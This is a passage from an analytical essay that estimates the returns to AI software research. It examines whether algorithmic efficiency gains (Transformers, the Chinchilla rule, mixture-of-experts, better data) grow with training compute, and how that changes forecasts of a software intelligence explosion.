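r = 1.25 / [γ × 1.39 + (1 − γ) × 0.47]

The returns to labour alone are (1 − γ) × r. This is the number of times A doubles in the long run for each doubling of labour, if compute stays fixed.

| Compute share, γ | Growth of research effort per year | r | Returns to labour alone | Returns to compute alone |
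|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6× | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.3× | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.67 | 3.0× | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4× | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Every row fits the same history. If all of the past software progress is attributed to labour, doubling the research workforce eventually makes software more than six times as efficient, whereas doubling it has no effect if all of the progress is attributed to compute. Choosing between the rows requires separate evidence on γ. Better measurement of total software progress would not help, because labour and compute have both grown throughout the period.

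r itself falls by a factor of three from the top of the table to the bottom, but the returns to labour fall from 2.7 to zero. The returns to labour matter more for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. They drop below 1 once γ exceeds about 0.36. That is in the middle of Besiroglu and colleagues' pooled estimates for computer vision. The higher γ suggested by the spending data, 0.59 to 0.75, would put the returns to labour between 0.3 and 0.5.

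Faster software progress raises all of these figures in proportion. If progress is 10-fold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the returns to labour are about 1.7 when γ is 0.4 and 0.7 when γ is 0.67. Faster labour growth lowers the figures. The example uses staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, but Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI since late 2022 is about 2.3-fold. Using 2.3-fold with γ at 0.4 lowers r from 1.5 to 1.2 and the returns to labour from 0.9 to 0.7.

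Forethought's Eth and Davidson acknowledge that growing compute, rather than human researchers, may have driven much of the past progress, and they lower their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware. With the growth rates in the worked example, halving the labour-only estimate corresponds to a γ of about 0.25, which is lower than almost any estimate of compute's share. They might defend cutting it only by half on the grounds that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

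Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction. With γ at about two-thirds, they divide their estimates of r by three, which lowers the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. This is the right correction if the number of papers reflects all research effort, including compute. If the number of papers reflects only the number of researchers, the original 1.89 was already too high, and dividing by three is too small a correction.

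### How to measure λ and β separately

The equation has three unknowns: λ, β and the constant θ. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating them requires at least four measurements of A, which give its growth over three periods. Random fluctuations increase the number needed. Most estimates for AI rely on a single average growth rate, so their separate values of λ and β come largely from prior assumptions.

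More measurements along a smooth trend would not help much, because each period would give the same information about r. Researchers need to see how progress responds when effort changes abruptly.

Two hypothetical companies both have an r of 1.5 and software that improves 3.5-fold a year. At the first, λ is 0.5 and β is 1/3. At the second, λ is 1 and β is 2/3. Both instantly double their research effort, which then grows at its old rate. Progress at the first company jumps to 5.9-fold a year, and the effect on the doubling time of A halves every 20 months. At the second, progress jumps to 12-fold a year, and the effect halves every ten months. Eventually both companies return to 3.5-fold a year, with software 2.8 times as efficient as it would have been without the doubling of effort. Researchers could therefore infer λ from the size of the initial jump, and the speed at which progress then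 slows would help them infer β.

Holding effort constant would measure β even more directly, because 1/g would then rise by β every year, whatever the value of λ. After two years of constant effort, software would improve 2.0-fold a year at the first company and 1.6-fold at the second. The unit problem would remain, because this method gives β only for the chosen measure of A.

Companies change their research effort abruptly, but usually for reasons connected with the research. A company that expects a breakthrough may hire more people and buy more chips beforehand, which makes λ look larger than it is. Assigning research budgets at random would avoid this, as in the trials proposed for measuring σ. The trial would need to run for several rounds on the same problem, so that teams had time to use up the easier ideas. Comparing the progress of teams with large and small budgets in the first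 round would give λ, and how quickly teams with constant budgets slow down would give β.

Evidence from chess suggests that passive observation will not be enough. Stockfish has more than a decade of frequent data on progress and effort, far more than any AI company has published. Yet Erdil and colleagues found that estimates of λ, β and even r change substantially with assumptions about random fluctuations. Across the fields they studied, they often could not show that any measure of research effort predicted progress better than assuming effort had no effect.

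## Do efficiency gains depend on the scale at which a model is trained?

Measures of software progress usually assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor, whatever the size of the model. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. Yet if software efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

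Better training data could explain part of that factor. The share of compute saved by each invention may also grow with scale, in which case developers gained more from the same few inventions each time they bought more chips.

### Parallel and diverging curves

When capability (vertical axis) is plotted against training compute (horizontal axis) on logarithmic scales, models of one design trained at different sizes form a rising line. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the first. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

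If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same at every scale and the gain is scale-invariant. If the new line is steeper, the distance widens as models grow, so the gain is scale-dependent. A steeper line can also start to the right of the old one and cross it later, in which case the algorithm makes small models worse and large models better.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency gain as a function of compute. If a model trained with the old algorithm uses compute C, and the new algorithm matches its performance with C/G(C), then G(C) is the gain at that scale. This study is separate from Gundlach's work on inference prices.

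The shape of this function follows from how training works. A language model's loss is its error in predicting text. Above a floor that no model can get below, loss tends to fall as a power of compute:

old algorithm: loss above floor = a × C_old^(−s)

new algorithm: loss above floor = b × C_new^(−t)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for C_old gives:

C_old = (a/b)^(1/s) × C_new^(t/s)

Dividing by C_new gives the gain:

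gain = (a/b)^(1/s) × C_new^(t/s − 1)

If s and t are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. If t is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute. For example, if s = 0.075 and t = 0.1, the power is 1/3, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large. An algorithm that saves a factor of 6 in a training run of 10^15 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) then saves a factor of 60 at 10^18 and 600 at 10^21, without any change to the algorithm.

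This formula uses the newer model's compute. Gundlach and colleagues' definition uses the older model's compute, which makes the power 1 − s/t, or 1/4 in the example. The gain "at 10^21 FLOP" is then about 120 instead of 600, even though the curves are the same.

### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues revised their figures in 2026, and the figures below are the revised ones unless stated otherwise. They started with a small Transformer, the design used in almost all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced its components one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed.

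Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula applied inside each unit of the network, improved efficiency by 1.17×, and a newer method of encoding word order improved it by 1.44×. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is, changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range (1.87×) and from using a modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters (1.67×).

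The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains predicted. Multiplying the separate gains from four of these changes predicts a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together gave only 1.33. With the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor included, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one old component in a modern design to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test exaggerates the old component's faults.

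The size of this effect depends on the method. Fitting lines through many training runs gives 1.33, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. None of these figures is close to the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

### Two changes whose gains grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training models at eight sizes, comparing Transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of up to 11 million. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was a leading design for language before 2017. It reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas a Transformer can process a whole passage at once.

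The Transformer's line was clearly steeper than the LSTM's. In the first version of the study, its efficiency gain over the LSTM grew from 6.3× at around 10^15 FLOP (revised later to 7.9×) to 26× at around 3×10^16 FLOP. A Transformer with the four older components had almost the same slope as the modern one, which suggests that the gains from refinements to the Transformer since 2017 don't depend on scale, at least at these sizes.

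The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the newer advice from the Chinchilla formula for loss, without training any models:

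loss = floor + u/N^m + v/D^n

Training compute is proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer increases N too quickly, the part of the loss that depends on N soon becomes negligible, while the part that depends on D shrinks slowly for lack of data. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules for choosing N and D perform about equally well near the sizes that Kaplan's team tested. Beyond those sizes, the efficiency gain from the newer Chinchilla rule keeps growing, though it stays below a factor of 10 over most of the range up to 10^24 FLOP.

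Extended to the training runs of 2023, all these results together account for a 3,360-fold gain, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,260, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes about 2.7. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 is unexplained. It could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations.

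### How far the lines can be extended

The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 scale in the first version is 1.3×10^22 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating a line across five orders of magnitude. If the exponent in the gain formula is off by 0.1, the gain at the 2023 scale is off by a factor of about three. That scale is a trend value for notable models, and the largest models of 2023 used far more compute.

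The first version's extrapolation can be partly checked at an intermediate point, 2017, where it puts the Transformer's gain at 91. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 20 to 50 from translation results published that year. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the extrapolated line may be too steep.

The LSTM baseline is another weak point. Gundlach and colleagues used a standard one-layer LSTM and left out improved variants developed after 2018. They tuned the learning rate with equal effort for every design, but removing dropout, a setting inherited from older LSTM work, cut one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. An improvement that large suggests there may be others. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better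 settings could narrow the gap between the two or change how it varies with scale.

Other evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs. A 2022 study of translation models, including a hybrid of the two designs, found little difference in how the models benefit from more data.

Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that efficiency gains should not be modelled as the same at every scale. That is fair for the sizes tested, where the gain clearly changes, but the evidence on how large the gain becomes in frontier models is much weaker.

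### The growth rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a company trains one Transformer a year with the same algorithm, and its training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM rises with the cube root of compute, the company's software seems to improve 1.6-fold a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the company's first model.

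Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in the first version of their paper, where the same series of models shows 63% annual growth in efficiency when compared with an LSTM and none when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, so a statement such as "software improves threefold a year" is incomplete without the old algorithm used for comparison and the scale. If the baseline is old enough, buying more chips can look like steady algorithmic progress, which matters for any estimate of the returns to research, r.

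Efficiency gains measured against an old baseline also include compute savings over training runs that no developer would have paid for, such as an LSTM trained with a thousand times the compute of a frontier Transformer. If LSTMs stopped improving at some size, no amount of compute would let them match a better Transformer, and the efficiency gain would be undefined.

### Other algorithms at other scales

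Sanderson and colleagues proposed a similar distinction a few months before Gundlach's study. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only at high compute. They sorted seven well-known advances into these two categories, using published results to estimate the gains.

The compute-dependent advances include the Transformer, with a gain of 20 to 50. They also include sparse attention (4.8 to 7), in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (7 to 11), which use only part of the network for each token. The compute-independent advances have smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and 1.67 for layer normalisation, which stabilises the network's internal values.

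*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, attributes "perhaps ~99%" of historical gains to compute-dependent advances. The midpoints of the team's estimates give a share of about 88% on a logarithmic scale. This matches Gundlach's figure only by coincidence, since the two lists contain different advances. Multiplying separately measured gains is also unreliable, as Gundlach's combined tests showed.

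Most estimates of these gains come from comparisons at a single scale. The lower estimate for the Transformer, for instance, compares a translation model that took 3.3×10^18 FLOP to train with an older one that took 7.7×10^19. The saving is large, but one comparison can't show whether it grows with scale.

Sanderson and colleagues tested some of the advances at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows their results alongside those from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025), which compared ten optimisers. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

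| Change | Source | Gain in smaller model | Gain in larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Sanderson and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Sanderson and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Sanderson and colleagues | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Sanderson and colleagues | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | Sanderson and colleagues | 3.48 | 1.80 |
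| Matrix-based optimisers instead of AdamW | Ma | 1.4 (0.1 billion parameters) | 1.1 (1.2 billion parameters) |

The first two rows fit the label "compute-dependent", since both methods harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one. But the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half.

These experiments are too small to support firm conclusions. Training stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. The results also seem to contain an error. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give gains above 1 under the team's definition. Correcting this would strengthen the case that the benefit of these two methods grows with scale.

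Ma's results, which come from larger models and more careful tuning, conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' view that optimisers are scale-invariant. Gundlach and colleagues base this view on their own small runs and a study of Muon, a matrix-based optimiser. If Ma's trend continues, Muon and similar methods would bring almost no gain at the frontier.

Evidence suggests that the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, treated it as a constant factor of 2. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain over an ordinary, "dense" Transformer rises as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

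They checked the prediction by training a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. This comparison confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the rest of the study. The compute figure also counts only arithmetic, and all 17.5 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, so the saving in hardware is probably smaller.

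Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues from these results that Gundlach's team may have understated the role of scale. Replacing their constant gain of 2 with one that grows with compute would push the scale-dependent share above 88%. It would also mean that recent models' advantage over dense Transformers has grown with compute instead of staying at a constant factor.

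### Better data

The experiments on algorithms don't test better training data. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets, because datasets differ in difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues used a rough figure from earlier research, which found that most common web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data matters far more than this. According to Epoch AI's account of the argument, developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend heavily on this data. Data can produce large measured gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

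Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model-building recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

They describe the data and recipe gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The efficiency figures suggest more overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain.

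The 12-fold gain is large enough to cover the 6.5-fold gap in Gundlach's accounts. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because well-chosen data can raise benchmark scores in ways that may not lower loss on a fixed text.

Gains from better data may also depend on scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which can absorb only a limited amount. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. Forethought similarly cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but its benefit declined as compute increased, until it was best not to filter. Better recipes may matter more at scale, because many of them are meant to prevent large training runs from failing. The ratio of data gains to recipe gains at 10^19 FLOP is therefore weak evidence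 about the ratio at the frontier.

Epoch AI thinks both data and scale-dependence are important. Its strongest evidence for data is that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 even though training compute didn't grow much. Gains that appear only when training runs get larger can't explain this improvement.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning after the main training run. The model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The loss curves discussed so far don't cover this stage.

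The benefits of reinforcement learning may depend on scale. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to reinforce, so the base model must already be fairly capable. Millidge says reinforcement learning began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward. Forethought says small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves as well as their height.

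Forethought considers this suggestive but knows of no work that measures the gain as a function of compute, as Gundlach's team did for loss. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes last, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and training. Another difficulty is that its main value may lie in helping models with unfamiliar kinds of task, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that.

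### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what scale-dependence could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold. Raising A above 100 does not increase capability until the developer has more compute.

They also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for anything else, and no way to test algorithms at scales they couldn't afford. With compute fixed, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

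One result from the same paper supports this explanation, because it suggests that people who keep the target fixed and look for savings do find them. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs played no part. Training time is not the same as compute, and some of the fall may come from using chips more fully. But even a tenth of the improvement would far exceed the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach's team measured for four refinements to the Transformer.

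Finding algorithms that help only at large scale is a separate problem. Gundlach and colleagues note that such algorithms look unimpressive in small tests, and that some may even look harmful. Josephson concludes that access to large amounts of compute is itself a research advantage. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs worldwide are at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains.

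Growing compute also makes these gains easier to notice. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

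## How do scale-dependent gains change estimates of the returns to research?

When an algorithm's gain grows with scale, part of the measured growth in software efficiency comes from buying more chips. Crediting all of that growth to research makes the estimate of r, the returns to research, too high for a world in which compute is fixed.

### Splitting measured growth into discovery and scaling

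Let C be training compute, and suppose that efficiency, measured against some old algorithm, has the form:

A = D × C^κ

D is the part of the gain that comes from discovery. The exponent κ (kappa) describes how strongly the gain from known algorithms depends on scale. At κ = 0.25, ten times the compute makes the same algorithms 1.8 times as efficient relative to the old one. In growth rates:

measured growth of A = growth of D + κ × growth of C

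With compute fixed, the last term is zero, so the relevant returns are:

r = (measured growth of A − κ × growth of C) / growth of R

In the earlier worked example, software grows at a continuous rate of 1.25, training compute at 1.39 and research effort at 0.84. The table shows how r changes with κ. The last column gives the returns to labour alone when compute's share of research effort, γ, is 0.4.

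| κ | Growth from scaling | Growth from discovery | r | Returns to labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Compute therefore lowers the returns to labour in two ways. Experiment compute helps researchers find ideas, and training compute makes some of those ideas more valuable. Companies have expanded both at the same time, so past trends alone can't separate the two effects.

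### Two corrections in opposite directions

Anson Ho raised this problem in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay. Existing models attribute software progress to research effort alone, or to research effort and experiment compute. Ho knows of none that also counts the growth of training compute, so these models could heavily overstate the returns to research.

Ho also thinks some of the same estimates assume software improves too slowly, at 3-fold a year instead of about 10-fold, which would make r too low. He considers the net effect unclear, though he ended up thinking a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before.

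Moving from 3-fold to 10-fold adds 1.2 to the continuous growth rate. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the decomposition implies that κ would have to be about 0.87 for the two corrections to cancel.

The available evidence suggests a lower κ. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study of scale-dependence, the total gain over the algorithms of the early 2010s is 155-fold at 10^18 FLOP and 21,400-fold at 10^23, which implies a κ of about 0.43. At that value, 10-fold annual progress still gives an r of about 2.0 in the worked example, compared with 1.3 for 3-fold progress with no correction. So if software does improve 10-fold a year, the upward correction is larger than the downward one. But the 10-fold figure includes gains from better data and later training stages, for which nobody has measured κ.

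### How much past progress came from scaling?

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms use the same two totals to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had been held at 10^18 FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. This removes about half of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so r also falls by half.

The doubling times assume that the gains took eight years. Epoch AI converts nearly the same total into growth of 2.23-fold a year, which implies that the gains took more than twelve years and that the doubling times are roughly 10 and 20 months. The ratio between the doubling times is the same either way, so r still halves. The revised study by Gundlach and colleagues is consistent with this. They can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, out of an estimated 22,000-fold, which is at most 46%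 of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Tom Davidson took this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He wrote that if progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, which "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

But the size of the correction depends on the scale at which compute is fixed. Frontier training runs now use around 10^26 FLOP, so the effect of freezing compute at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to the effect of freezing it today. Forethought acknowledges that the doubling time would differ at another scale. If developers had used 10^23 FLOP per run from the beginning, the same discoveries would have produced the full 21,400-fold gain without any growth in compute.

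A more natural choice is to measure each discovery's gain at the scale researchers were using when they made it, since a company that gets no new chips is stuck at that scale. In the first version of Gundlach's study, the Transformer gave a gain of about 91-fold in 2017, and all the scale-invariant changes together gave about 2.6-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data gave between nothing and 10-fold when it appeared. Multiplying these gives a gain of between 240-fold and 2,400-fold, or 55% to 78% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which lowers r by between a fifth and just under a half. The calculation relies on the study's long extrapolation from small models, so it is only a rough guide.

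### Davidson's correction

By November, Davidson had come to think the problem was small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that r needs lowering but argues that the amount depends on how companies measure progress.

Davidson's first example uses invented numbers to illustrate a large error. Suppose researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and companies then scale up to 10^25, where the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4. Crediting all of this saving to the discovery would include the benefit of a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson says the gain without that increase is a factor of 1.1, but he gives that figure for 10^20 FLOP. Interpolating between his two points gives about 1.8 at 10^22, so the correction would be smaller than he suggests.

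He then considers a company that compares each model with the one before. It trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. The company calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms that matching the new model with those algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

To measure the gain for a world with fixed compute, the company should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 2.5. The continuous growth rate falls from 1.20 to 0.92, and r falls by about a quarter.

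A third way to compare the same algorithms is to measure how little compute the new ones need to match the *old* model. If both scaling curves are straight lines on logarithmic scales, Davidson's numbers imply that the new algorithms need 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a gain of only 2.1×.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Compute with 2025 algorithms | Compute with 2026 algorithms | Gain | Continuous growth rate |
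|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the new model | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Compute of the old model | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Capability of the old model | 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 0.73 |

### Why frequent comparisons reduce the error

Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. This helps because the error in each comparison is the product of two changes: how much steeper the scaling curve has become since the last model, and how much training compute has grown. Halving the interval roughly halves both changes, so each error is a quarter as large, and there are twice as many of them in a year. The yearly error is approximately:

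(yearly increase in κ × yearly growth of C) / number of comparisons per year

With Davidson's numbers, a yearly comparison overstates the growth rate by 0.29. If the improvements arrived evenly over the year, quarterly comparisons would overstate it by only 0.07, and the correction to r would shrink from about 24% to 7%.

Even the yearly figure may be too pessimistic for a typical year. In Davidson's example, κ rises by 0.26 in twelve months, whereas Gundlach's first results imply a rise of about 0.43 over more than a decade, mostly from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The error would be much smaller than a quarter in years without a change of that kind, but it could be larger in a year with another advance as important as the Transformer.

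The correction also matters less when progress is faster. If measuring at the new scale inflated a 10-fold annual gain by the same factor as in Davidson's example, the true gain would be 7.5-fold and r would fall by only an eighth.

This is a good defence of one kind of measurement, but Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their gains. He suspects that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains come from comparisons like his, and no company has published the calculation. The published estimates of r use other data.

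### What the published estimates compare

Some estimates of r track the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. This is the comparison in the last row of the table, and it gives a lower growth rate than holding compute fixed. These estimates may therefore be too low for a world with fixed compute. Ho's description of existing estimates of r as "drastic overestimates" does not hold for all of them.

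Estimates from statistical models are harder to correct. Most of these models assume scale-invariant gains, so it isn't clear which scale their estimates apply to. The gains attributed to research may include some that came from larger training runs, as Ho fears, but the size of the error depends on which AI models are in the data.

Tadepalli's estimate already includes a partial correction for scale-dependent gains. One of the four rates he averages, with a weight of one-sixth, counts only the scale-invariant gains from Gundlach's first version, which come to 0.09 a year. Dropping that rate would raise his r from 1.07 to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower r to about 0.1.

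The 0.09 figure is too low to represent progress at fixed compute because it leaves out the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Even at 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was several times as efficient as its predecessor. Forethought's 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP works out at about 0.4 to 0.6 a year, depending on the period over which it is measured. Using this range instead of 0.09 would raise Tadepalli's r slightly, to between 1.13 and 1.17.

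Larger training runs can also inflate the inference half of Tadepalli's average. Developers can use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the finished model, either by training a small model for longer or by distilling a larger model into it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that increasing training compute by one to two orders of magnitude reduces inference compute by roughly one. That corresponds to a κ of 0.5 to 1 for inference, higher than the values for training.

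This trade-off is one reason why the price of a given capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, far faster than the 3.2-fold that Tadepalli uses. If the 3.2-fold figure still includes some of this effect, his r is still too high for a world in which training compute stays fixed. This matters because uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration.

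### Larger training runs may make ideas easier to find

Comparing successive models at the old scale removes the gains that known algorithms get from larger runs, but it can't show whether researchers would have found those algorithms without the larger runs.

Forethought describes two pictures of research. If most gains are scale-invariant, researchers draw from one pool of possible improvements, and a larger training run changes neither the pool nor the value of what they find. If most gains are scale-dependent, each increase in scale as compute grows opens a new pool, which researchers gradually use up.

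One way to put the second picture into the Jones equation is to let difficulty depend on software progress relative to training compute:

growth rate of A = θ × (A/C^ψ)^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent ψ (psi) measures how quickly larger training runs add to the pool. If inputs grow at constant rates, software growth settles at:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R + ψ × growth rate of C

The correction to r has the same form as before, with ψ in place of κ. But ψ describes what researchers can find, so measuring progress more often doesn't remove it. A company could measure A perfectly every month and still overestimate how well research would go without new chips. If ψ were 0.25, r in the worked example would be 1.1, but dividing growth rates would still give 1.5.

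In this model, progress would slow gradually after a freeze. Compute has grown quickly, so researchers have probably not had time to use up the ideas that work at today's scale. Progress could stay fast for a while before the lack of new pools of ideas slowed it.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also *raise* estimates of progress at fixed compute. If each scale has its own pool of algorithmic improvements, past pools may be weak evidence about later ones, and a later pool might be richer. If a software intelligence explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, there might be many algorithms to find that are useless at 10^27.

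This makes any forecast based on past r less reliable, and the forecast could be too high or too low. The case for expecting richer pools is weaker. Forethought points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain yet can do much that no other primate's can, and that organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising 10. These analogies make a richer pool conceivable but don't provide a value for r. Forethought calls scale-dependence only weak evidence that inferences from past progress are invalid.

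### Looking for gains at a fixed scale

Automated researchers don't have to repeat the search that human researchers carried out while compute was growing. Ho lists several ways they could get around the bottleneck. They could find algorithms that bring large gains at the existing scale, whether or not those gains would grow with more compute. They could also collect many smaller scale-invariant improvements, or work on data, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

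Ho suspects that this would be hard, because human researchers would otherwise have found such gains already. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, developers expected ever-larger training runs and looked for methods to suit them. Progress in the year to early 2026, when training compute grew little, also supports the optimists' view. But experiment compute kept growing, so that year doesn't show how research would go with a fixed stock of chips.

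Better data might not depend on scale in the same way as better algorithms. In his September article, Davidson expects data to become harder to improve once it surpasses what the best human experts can produce, because AI systems would have to create higher-quality material instead of extracting it from people and existing software. He argues that this would slow every later step by about the same proportion. In the Jones equation, that would lower the constant θ without changing r.

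A shortage of experiment compute could make scale-dependent gains harder to find. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses what scale-dependence means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips equally, each has a thousandth as much compute, which may be too little to notice a method that helps only in large runs. Pooling their compute would allow larger tests, but fewer of them.

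### Measurements that could settle the size of the correction

The most useful data would be both of Davidson's calculations, the efficiency gain at the new model's scale and the gain at the old model's scale, for several successive models. The difference would show how much of each company's reported progress depends on larger runs. In his example, the extra training run would use a third as much compute as the new model, and a company could use less by extrapolating from smaller runs. Davidson asks companies to publish these figures.

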